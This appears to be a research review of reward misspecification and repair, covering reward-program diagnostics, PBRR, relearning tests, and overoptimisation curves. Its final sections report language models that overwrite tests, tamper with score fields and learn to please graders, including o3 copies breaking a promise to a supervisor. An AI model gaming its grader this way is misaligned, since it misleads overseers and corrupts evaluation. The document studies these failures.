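The automatic warnings come from simple rules applied to the trial run:

- reward hacking: average reward above 0.5 and success below 20%
- weak shaping: average reward below 0.1 and success below 10%
- plateau: success between 10% and 70% that has stopped improving after more than 1,000 episodes

The first rule would correctly flag the circling agent, but it can also flag an agent that is making good progress. For example, the final DoorKey program above gives a total reward of 0.5 for the key and the door. An agent that always opens the door but reaches the goal in only one episode out of ten averages about 0.6. It has learned two of the three steps, yet the prompt for the next draft will include "REWARD HACKING DETECTED". Wang and colleagues suspect that such a blunt label pushes the model to overcorrect.

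They tested the rules by removing them one at a time, with three seeds per test. Without the reward-hacking rule, success rose from 71% to 100% in KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% in DoorKey-8×8. They conclude that the rule was raising false alarms and making the model damage rewards that worked.

The false alarms are plausible, but this test can't show how much harm they do. Average KeyCorridor success over three seeds fell from 71% to 18% when the plateau rule was removed, but that rule never fires in a 500-episode trial, so the drop was due to chance. Since chance alone can move the average by 53 points, a rise of 29 points is weak evidence.

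No rule detects a misread interface, the most common failure in grid worlds. If a program depends on a field that doesn't exist, both numbers stay low, so the failure will usually look like weak shaping. The model may then enlarge a bonus that the agent can never receive. The fixed list does mention action numbers, which may partly explain why it works so well.

Better observations seem to help more than finer thresholds. Lengthening the trial run from 300 to 800 episodes raised average success over three environments from 62% to 96%, again with three seeds. But giving the model more information does not always help. In KeyCorridor, removing the text descriptions of events raised success from 55.2% to 86.8%. The descriptions included progress on irrelevant objects, and the model seems to have written rewards for that progress.

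### Bad programs and bad luck

Two agents can end up with different success rates because their reward programs differ or because training went differently. If f is the program and J the final performance, the total variance divides as

Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

The first term is the variance of the programs' average results, and the second is the average variance among agents trained on the same program. If three programs always gave 99% and two always gave 1%, all the variance would be in the first term.

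Wang and colleagues estimated the shares as percentages of the variance. They trained 25 agents per environment, using the same five training seeds for each of five programs.

| Environment | Program | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| KeyCorridor | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19 | 23 | 57 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7 | 30 | 63 |

The remainder includes interactions, such as a program that works with some seeds and fails with others. Five programs are very few for this kind of estimate. The 95% interval for the program's share is 66% to 100% in DoorKey and 0% to 90% in KeyCorridor, so only the DoorKey result is clear.

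In DoorKey, a draft either works or it doesn't, almost regardless of training luck, which also explains why picking the best of three succeeds. If each draft works with a probability of 0.583, the one-shot success rate, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%, close to the measured 92.3%. When the program matters this much, it is worth revising it or choosing the best of several. In Hopper, where the program's estimated share is 7%, a better program is unlikely to change much.

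### Robots with no finish line

The two robot tasks, running and hopping, have no success criterion. Their standard reward is dense and measures forward speed at every step. The software therefore recorded a success rate of zero for every agent. Average rewards were around 2,000, far above the 0.5 threshold, so the reward-hacking warning fired in every round and the model removed reward terms that had been helping.

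Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the two halves of the trial run and warns if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This ended the false alarms but did not improve the rewards. The two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, scored 2,215 with revised rewards and 2,190 with first drafts, a difference well within chance. Hopper scored 472 with revised rewards and 485 with first drafts. With no added reward, it reached 882 after 1,600 training episodes instead of 1,000, so its problem was too little training, which diagnosing the reward could not fix.

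### From grid worlds to larger systems

The failure types probably generalize better than the success rates. A short trial with three other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) suggested that unreliable first drafts are not unique to Haiku, though three seeds per environment are too few to rank the models. Stronger models may well misread interfaces less often, but a repeated bonus adds up the same way whichever model writes it. The problem gets worse in longer episodes because the agent can collect the bonus on more steps.

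Wang and colleagues did not run Eureka on the same tasks, so their study can't show whether debugging beats a large search. They trained all their agents with PPO, and another algorithm might succeed with a reward that PPO fails with. Their programs also relied on labelled facts that an agent working from raw images doesn't have.

The bigger obstacle is measuring the success rate. The reward-hacking rule compares the reward with an independent, error-free record of whether the agent reached the goal. A grid world supplies that record automatically, but for a shopping agent it would have to come from a fallible judge. If a success check counts a thrown package as a delivery, the rule will not detect the hack.

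## Preference-Based Reward Repair: correcting a flawed proxy

Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite whole reward programs. A designer whose reward already works in most situations may prefer instead to keep it and learn a correction for the situations where it is wrong, since a new reward can introduce new mistakes.

### A written reward as evidence

An early step in this direction was *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so the reward leaves out lava. A robot that follows this reward on a map with lava may drive straight through it.

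Their method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × U)

Here U is the expected true return of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. On maps without lava, a lava penalty of 10, no penalty and a bonus of 10 all produce the same behaviour, so the proxy is no evidence for one over another. The robot samples several candidate rewards and plans for the worst of them, which keeps it away from lava.

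In simulation, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. *Inverse Reward Design* notes that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. A bigger problem for repair is that the method assumes the reward works in the environment it was written for. The CoastRunners score failed in the game it came from, and inverse reward design would have treated circling the lagoon as evidence of what the designers wanted.

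### Simulators with known mistakes

Testing a repair method requires tasks where the proxy is wrong and the researchers know the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine such proxies in four simulators, covering highway traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks, and in some tests by training them longer or giving them finer control or better sensors.

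Greater capability lowered the true return for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them the drop was sudden. In a traffic task with average speed as the proxy for short commutes, small networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the highway. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the stopped car's passengers stuck on the ramp. In Riverraid, however, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true return.

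Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable. None of their detectors was reliable. On at least one task per detector, it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More recent work builds similar tests for language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, for example, includes a coding task in which the model can overwrite the tests that grade it.

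### Adding a correction to the proxy

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) also relies on a contrast with a second policy, but uses it to change the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the repaired reward for moving from state s to s′ by action a as

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

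The proxy never changes, and g is a neural network that starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect k trajectories from this policy and k from a fixed reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a judge which trajectory is better in each of the k² pairs that contain one of each.
4. Retrain g from scratch on all the labels collected so far.

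The pairing in the second and third steps makes the exploration targeted. The new policy is trained to maximize the current reward, so its trajectories are likely to contain behavior that the reward overrates. The reference policy provides different trajectories for comparison, since the judge would have little basis for choosing between two that exploit the same loophole.

To train g, PBRR divides the labelled pairs into D⁺, which the original proxy ranks the same way as the judge, and D⁻, which it doesn't. If g(τ) is the total discounted correction along trajectory τ, the loss is

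L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean over D⁻ of g(τ_better)²

The first term, L_pref, is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty on the repaired reward, and it keeps the reward consistent with the judge's preferences. The second term discourages changes to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, so that repairing one part of the reward doesn't damage another. The third applies to pairs that the proxy ranks incorrectly. It penalises any correction to the trajectory the judge preferred, so the way to fix the ranking with the smallest penalty is to lower the other trajectory's score.

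The last two terms rest on assumptions that can fail. For example, a proxy can rank two trajectories correctly and still give both the wrong scores. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ therefore shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, which gradually gives the labels more influence.

### One repair by hand

A comparison determines only the difference between two scores, so raising the better trajectory's score would match the judge's preference as well as lowering the worse one's. A small example shows why the choice matters.

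Suppose a robot chooses once between watering a bed of three tomato plants, watering a separate bed of four, and standing in a sprinkler that makes all seven plants look watered. The true reward is the number of plants watered, and the proxy reward is the number that look watered. The reference policy always waters the bed of three.

The robot trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler, but the judge prefers the small bed. The proxy scores the sprinkler 7 and the small bed 3, so it gives the judge's preference a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. With λ₂ set to 1, each of the three corrections in the table puts the small bed 2 points ahead.

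| | True reward | Proxy | Sprinkler lowered by 6 | Small bed raised by 6 | Each moved by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Small bed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Large bed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bradley–Terry penalty | | 4.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Penalty from the third term | | 0 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Robot's next choice | | sprinkler | large bed | small bed | small bed |

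The Bradley–Terry penalty is the same for all three corrections. The third term favours lowering the sprinkler's reward, and only that correction sends the robot to the large bed, the best choice. Raising the small bed's reward would teach the robot to copy the reference policy.

In the next round, the judge prefers the large bed to the small one. The proxy already ranks them in that order, so the second term keeps their scores unchanged and the repair is finished. A method that compared random pairs from n options would need n/2 comparisons on average before one included the overrated option, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove for a similar case.

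The comparison doesn't determine how far to lower the sprinkler's score. The penalty keeps shrinking as that score falls, so in this example the length of training sets the limit.

The preference for lowering scores can also stop the search too early. If there were also a greenhouse with ten tomato plants, which the proxy wrongly scored at 2, the robot would still settle on the large bed, the judge would still prefer it to the small one, and nothing would prompt the robot to try the greenhouse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. PBRR works best on an optimistic proxy, one that never scores anything below its true reward. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve behaviour that the proxy overrates.

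The paper also tests proxies meant to break the assumption that the proxy is optimistic. In a tomato-watering grid, three of the nine tomato squares were given a negative reward, and PBRR still came close to the best possible result but needed more labels. The pandemic test is less convincing because it makes the penalty for critical cases 20 times too small, which raises the reward and so leaves the proxy optimistic by the paper's own definition.

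### Four test environments

Three of the four main test environments come from Pan and colleagues, and the fourth, the tomato grid, comes from a 2017 collection of safety tests. In the insulin simulator, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy is the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues assigned these roles the other way round, so "true" here means only what the researchers chose to measure.

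| Environment | Proxy | Result of training on the proxy | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | average speed | self-driving cars block the ramp | imitates a few runs by a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Pandemic | health and the economy, but not political cost | strict lockdowns when infections are low | imitates real governments' responses | 6,241 |
| Insulin | cost of treatment | low costs and poor health | imitates a few runs by a standard controller | 1,521 |
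| Tomato grid | tomatoes that look watered | robot stays in the sprinkler | waters only a few tomatoes | 361 |

Training on these proxies can greatly reduce the true reward. In an earlier version of the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy trained on the proxy scored −599,000 on the true reward, compared with −72,600 for their base policy and −43,400 for a policy trained on the true reward.

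Their own remedy leaves the reward unchanged and penalises the policy for straying from situations that are common under the base policy. At its best, this closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 21% in the pandemic task. The main argument for changing the reward instead is that a policy kept close to a mediocre one has limited room to improve.

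### Results against five alternatives

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included this remedy among five baselines and used the true reward to choose its settings, an advantage that PBRR didn't have. Two of the other baselines learn a reward from scratch. One follows Christiano and colleagues and collects labels for the pairs on which several reward networks disagree most. The other compares the learned policy with the reference policy while keeping the two close.

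The remaining two baselines also add a correction to the proxy. One, from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a concurrent robotics project, fits the correction with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other adds the requirement to stay close to the reference policy.

Scores are scaled so that 0 matches the reference policy and 1 matches a policy trained on the true reward. After two rounds, PBRR scored well above every baseline in three environments, and in the traffic environment it matched learning from scratch. By the end it matched or beat every baseline in every environment, and it always outperformed its reference policy. Its scores also fluctuated less from round to round in every environment except insulin. This stability is useful in practice because a designer without the true reward can't tell a good round from a bad one.

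These results first came from three random seeds per method. With six more seeds, PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round in every environment except traffic, and no baseline was significantly better than PBRR once labelling had begun. But the nine-seed averages leave out the two best and two worst runs, so they would not show whether the repair had failed badly in two of the nine.

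In the tomato grid, the other methods struggled for different reasons. After 1,800 labels, the from-scratch method had been trained on many pairs in which the run with more visits to tomato squares was better. It learned to reward every entry to such a square, although only the first visit waters the plant, so the robot stayed at a single tomato. The residual method's robot headed for the sprinkler, so the labels compared only runs that did the same, some of which passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those tomatoes but provided no information about the rest of the garden.

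Both parts of PBRR contribute to its performance. Replacing its three-term loss with the ordinary one lowered its scores and made it less stable in all four environments. Even with the three-term loss, the two residual baselines were less efficient than PBRR, except in traffic. Removing just one of the two extra terms hurt performance only in the pandemic and insulin tasks, which suggests that either term can largely substitute for the other elsewhere.

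### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the true return lost while the method is still learning. In each round, regret is the gap between the best possible policy and the average of the two policies being compared. The theorem assumes that:

- a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of d known features;
- the judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true return;
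- the size of the weights is at most a known number W;
- the size of the features is below a known number B.

If the environment's dynamics are also known, then with high probability the total regret over T rounds is at most

Õ( C₁ (κ√λ · W + √d + BW√d) √(Td) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms, λ is the strength of regularisation when fitting the weights, and κ grows as the Bradley–Terry curve flattens for large differences in return. The √T factor matters most because if total regret grows like √T, average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces it about tenfold. A second theorem gives the same growth in T for unknown dynamics, with extra terms that depend on the numbers of states and actions.

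The constant C₁, which is at least 1 in the theorem, controls a safeguard. Before each comparison, the algorithm checks whether both policies could still be the best and whether comparing them would be informative enough. If either check fails, it compares the most informative pair of candidates instead. The theorem's guarantee matches that of an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues, up to the factor C₁.

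The four benchmark experiments turn off the safeguard by setting C₁ to 0, because the check is impractical with neural networks, so the theorem no longer applies. This version compares against the reference policy in every round. If that policy is worse than the best one, regret by this definition grows in proportion to T, though the repaired policy can still be excellent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the full algorithm for 50,000 rounds on three random environments with six states each, and regret grew more slowly than √T. To make this feasible, they shrank the theorem's margin of uncertainty, so the test supports the growth rate but not the constants.

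A separate theorem covers the version without the safeguard. It assumes that the judge never errs, that the labels cover every trajectory either policy can produce, and that the repaired reward agrees with all of them. Under these assumptions, once a round leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. If it were worse, the previous round's labels would have forced the reward to rank it lower, and training would have produced a different policy. The theorem also assumes that the judge compares how far each trajectory falls short of optimal decisions, whereas the simulated judge in the experiments compared total rewards.

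### Training new policies on the repaired reward

McKinney and colleagues had found that other learned rewards can fail a relearning test, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran one on the repaired rewards for the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. All three again produced near-optimal policies on average over three new random seeds.

Training then continued for longer than any policy had trained during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, it eventually deteriorated, after substantially more training than the repair had used.

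This fits what Pan and colleagues found about capability. Each round of repair exposes only the loopholes that a policy can find within its training budget, and a longer run can find others that no label covers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. The training length then becomes part of the specification that anyone reusing the reward has to know. Another round of labels on the longer-trained policy might close the new loophole, but they did not test this.

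### The reference policy and the judge

PBRR needs a reference policy, but apparently not a good one. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialised network, the results hardly changed. They conclude that the reference policy only has to visit different situations from the policy under repair. A random policy is always available in a simulator, but it would be unsafe to let one choose a real patient's insulin doses.

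PBRR's performance depends on the proxy it starts from. In the tomato grid, it failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random reward network instead of a designer's proxy. The paper recommends learning the reward from scratch when a task has no informative proxy.

The labels are the weakest part of the evidence because none came from people. A program generated them by comparing the true returns of each pair of trajectories and adding Bradley–Terry noise. Two rounds of the pandemic task require 12,482 comparisons, which would take a person about 104 hours at 30 seconds each. But these comparisons involve only 316 trajectories, so a person could score each trajectory once and let a program derive the comparisons.

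The insulin labels also probably differ from those a doctor would give after comparing the same records. Each trajectory covers 20 days, split into three segments to save memory. The program discounts rewards by 0.99 at every five-minute step, so the first 38 hours of a segment carry 99% of the weight and the remaining five days carry 1%.

Random mistakes seem manageable if they are rare. In the tomato grid, a 10% increase in the noise setting made no difference, but doubling it reduced performance. With the noise doubled, a judge who would have labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time does so only 75% of the time.

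Systematic mistakes could do more harm, but the experiments exclude them because the simulated judge uses the true reward. The sprinkler is a loophole because it makes dry plants look watered. A person watching through the robot's camera might prefer the sprinkler too, and PBRR would then leave the loophole in place.

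## Training a new agent on a frozen reward

New policies learned well from the rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired when trained for no longer than the policies used in the repair. Other learned rewards fail much sooner. This failure is easy to miss because most studies report results only for the agent that trained alongside the reward. They don't run a relearning test, which trains a new agent on the frozen reward.

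In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen rewards in Atari games, but gave the test only about half a page. McKinney and colleagues devoted a whole study to this kind of test and looked for what makes the failures better or worse.

### Longer training, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues used the method of Christiano and colleagues but replaced the human judge with a program. The program compared random pairs of 50-step segments according to the true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. They ran 50 cycles of gathering, comparing and retraining. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large movements.

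The researchers varied how long the data-gathering agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps per round (one million in total) to 160,000 (eight million in total). The judge made 2,000 comparisons either way. Each setting had ten runs, and five new agents trained on each of the resulting rewards.

As the data-gathering agent trained longer, it ran better, but new agents trained on its reward ran worse. Choosing a reward by the data-gathering agent's performance would therefore have favored rewards that were worse for training new agents.

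The likely reason is data coverage. An agent that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds soon runs well, so most of the comparisons are between two good runs. The slower-improving agent supplied segments ranging from poor to good. A new agent starts with random movements and needs a reward that can distinguish slightly useful movements from useless ones. The data-gathering agent relied less on the final reward for this because it had already learned to run using earlier versions of the reward.

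McKinney and colleagues offer the coverage explanation as a hypothesis. They did not test it directly, for example by adding mediocre runs to the dataset from the longest training. The effect also did not appear in a ten-by-ten grid, where longer training did not hurt the new agents' performance. The learned reward in that grid still drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores differences of scale and potential-based shaping. A reward can therefore become less accurate overall without becoming less useful for training agents.

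### False peaks and ensembles

The two-room grid shows more clearly what goes wrong. It measures 20 squares by 20, with a gap two squares wide connecting the rooms, and the data seldom covered the outer room. When a single network supplied the reward, some new agents did much better than the agent that gathered the data, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. Every new agent now did at least as well as its data-gathering agent. The data-gathering agents performed about the same with one network as with five, so the difference appeared only in the relearning test.

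Averaging works here because the networks' false peaks are in different places. If one network scores an unvisited square 10 points too high and the other four score it correctly, the average is only 2 points too high, which may be too little to draw an agent away from the inner room. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single network's.

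But the five networks learn from overlapping data, so they can share a mistake that averaging won't correct. McKinney and colleagues warn that a fix that works in small experiments may not work at larger scale.

Better data would address the cause more directly. McKinney and colleagues describe earlier work in which Reddy and colleagues asked people to score imagined trajectories, generated by a model of the environment, so that the learned reward would cover places the agent had not been. This requires a good model. Random trajectories are easier to collect, but a few of them may not be enough. In the two-room grid, a tenth of the comparisons came from the agent's initial random runs, and single networks still produced false peaks.

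### Low average error, high regret

Designers usually check a reward model by its average error on data it hasn't seen, drawn from the same source as its training data. A small example shows what this check can miss. An agent chooses once among three actions with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The first two each make up 49.5% of the data, and the third makes up 1%. The learned reward is exact on the first two but scores the third at 2. Its mean error is

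0.495 × 0 + 0.495 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02

This is only 2% of the true reward's range, yet a policy trained on the learned reward will always choose the worst action.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. Regret here is the share of the possible return that a policy loses:

regret(π) = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst)

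J is the expected true return, and regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues measure error as in the example, by averaging the absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over the data and dividing by the range of the true reward. They call a data distribution safe for a given error ε and regret L if every learned reward with a mean error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

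Their first result is reassuring. If the data give every action in every state some probability, a small enough mean error guarantees low regret. The one-step case shows why. A worse action can only win if the errors on it and on the best action add up to at least the gap between their true rewards. Each error counts towards the mean in proportion to how often the action appears, so with rewards between 0 and 1,

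regret ≤ ε / p_min

where p_min is the probability of the rarest action. In the example this gives 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, which guarantees nothing, since regret can't exceed 1. With a mean error below 0.01, the worst action could not have won.

That condition is hard to meet in a large environment. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different answers of 20 tokens each. Whatever the data distribution, the rarest answer has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹⁴, and the permitted error is similarly tiny.

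The second result is negative. If a policy has a regret of at least L and the actions it takes make up less than ε of the data, then some learned reward has a mean error below ε and makes that policy optimal. One such reward gives the highest available value to everything the bad policy does and matches the true reward everywhere else. Its errors are large but fall on less than ε of the data, so the mean error stays small.

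Collecting different data doesn't always help. For a mean error of ε, every data distribution is unsafe if the environment has at least 1/ε bad policies with no actions in common. Probabilities add up to 1, so the actions of at least one of those policies have a total probability of ε or less in the data. When ε is 0.02, fifty such policies are enough, and a language model can probably phrase a harmful answer in more than fifty ways.

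These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward fits the data, but not that training a network will produce it. A network that generalises sensibly might score all fifty phrasings low after training on two. McKinney and colleagues' single networks sometimes produced false peaks, but not always, which suggests that the worst case can happen in practice but isn't inevitable.

### What a penalty for straying can fix

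A common defence is regularisation, which here means penalising the policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy. Training then maximises

J_learned(π) − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

J_learned is the expected return under the learned reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those of the reference policy. For a one-step choice, the solution is

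π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(R_learned(a) / λ)

Suppose the reference policy chooses the three actions as often as they appear in the data.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of choices going to the worst action | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| reference policy, no training | 1% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 49% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.00 |

A strong penalty prevents the collapse, but the policy barely improves on the reference and stays far below the 1.00 it could reach with a correct reward. If the penalty is weakened enough, the policy goes back to optimizing the false score.

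Two learned rewards with the same mean error can need different weights. If the worst action makes up 0.2% of the data instead of 1%, and the learned reward scores it at 10 instead of 2, the mean error is still 0.02. But with λ at 1, which was safe before, the policy now chooses the worst action 95% of the time.

The KL penalty grows too slowly as actions become rarer to offset the possible error in the learned reward. If a policy always chooses an action to which the reference policy gives probability p, its KL divergence is log(1/p), which rises only from 4.6 to 6.2 when p falls from 1% to 0.2%. The learned reward can overrate that action by ε/p within the same mean error ε, and this amount rises fivefold. Fluri and colleagues prove that, for this kind of reason, a reward with low mean error can still produce a poor policy despite regularisation if the reference policy gives bad actions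 a small enough probability. Laidlaw and colleagues base their penalty on chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily, rising from 99 to 499 in the same comparison.

Regularisation is useful when the reference policy is already good and the designer wants a modest improvement. Even with regularisation, a low average error in the reward doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will perform well.

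### Best-of-n with one bad score in a hundred

Selecting among finished trajectories involves no training, but it searches for high scores all the same. Suppose the three actions are now three kinds of trajectory, and a policy produces them at the same rates as before. Best-of-n picks an overscored one whenever at least one turns up:

P(overscored pick) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| n | Chance of an overscored pick | Average learned score of the pick | Average true reward of the pick |
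|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |

The true reward peaks at five attempts and then falls, while the learned score keeps rising. ARMAP's budget was 10 trajectories on two benchmarks and 100 on the Game of 24, so a 1% error rate would have mattered most in the Game of 24.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that overscoring is equally likely on every task. If the reward model overscores only on certain kinds of task, the average chance of a bad pick is lower. In the extreme case, where it overscores everything on 1% of tasks and nothing elsewhere, the chance stays at 1% however large n is. The calculation also assumes that an overscored trajectory scores higher than every good one, which might not be true if the error is small.

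Reward models can be least reliable when they give high scores, which is where errors do the most damage. McKinney and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that a language-model reward model predicted people's choices less accurately as its scores for the answers rose.

### The curves of overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) systematically measured the rise and fall of the true reward. People's judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

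They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance from the initial policy:

d = √KL(π ‖ π_initial)

For best-of-n, the divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.81 for five attempts, 1.40 for ten and 3.62 for a hundred. The change in the gold score followed two formulas:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which errors in the proxy reduce it. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

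Suppose α is 1. With β at 0.25, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2, or about 150 attempts, after rising by 1. With β at 0.5, it peaks at a distance of 1, or about 6 attempts, after rising by 0.5. A less accurate reward model lowers the highest achievable gold score and makes the score peak sooner.

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not improve the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not peak at a noticeably smaller distance. This differs from Pan and colleagues' results with hand-written proxies, where more capable agents often found worse loopholes.

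The experiment's main weakness is its gold model, a neural network of the same general kind as the proxies. It probably shared some of their errors, so answers that both it and a proxy overrated would have counted as real improvements. The values of α and β come from 2022 language models and can't be carried over to current ones. The rise and fall is more general, since it appears even in the three-action example.

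### Forecasting which behaviours spread

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formulas describe the total score. More recent studies measure individual behaviours, which is more useful for learning what a policy does to earn its reward.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning to predict how training will change the model. Training uses GRPO, which generates several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group's, and training shifts the policy towards each answer in proportion to its advantage. How much a behaviour grows therefore depends on how common it already is and on its average advantage.

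Suppose two ways of cheating earn the same extra reward, but one appears in 1% of answers and the other in 0.01%. A batch of 1,000 answers will contain about ten examples of the first, but only about one batch in ten will contain the second, so training can seldom reinforce it.

The report's equation has one constant, fitted on a single training run. Across 318 runs, its predictions of the gain in each reward component had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. This was better than predicting from the pass@k ceiling alone, the level the model could already reach with the best of k attempts. The equation also accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

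The number of runs is large and the tool is useful, but the 0.79 applies to gains in the training reward. A designer can use the tool to forecast a hack only after identifying that hack and counting how often it occurs. A hack that never appears in the initial sample would get a forecast of zero, even though training might make it possible later.

A designer also can't rely on ordinary test scores to reveal the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, including copying text to satisfy an automatic metric and tampering with an exposed score field. In some cases, normal performance held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, so it would not have shown the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Some of the shortcuts also spread through further training or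 became harder to remove.

### Models that pursue the grader's approval

A reward can be correct throughout training and still produce a policy with the wrong aim. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run right. A language model can learn a more general substitute for its task. It can work out what its grader, such as a reward model or a set of software tests, scores highly and produce that.

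*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. The CoastRunners agent exploited its score without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards the right things.

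The two kinds of model can act identically in training, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They did this by training the model further on synthetic documents, such as invented memos, articles and style guides. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only what each party likes, never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

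Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. The second authority is also necessary because, in early experiments with only one, models often assumed that the others would agree with it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

If R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the model shows feature f when the grader prefers it and the other authority doesn't, the measure is

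Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithms let the researchers compare features that start out rare with features that start out common.

The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

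They then applied it to copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the work.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
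| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

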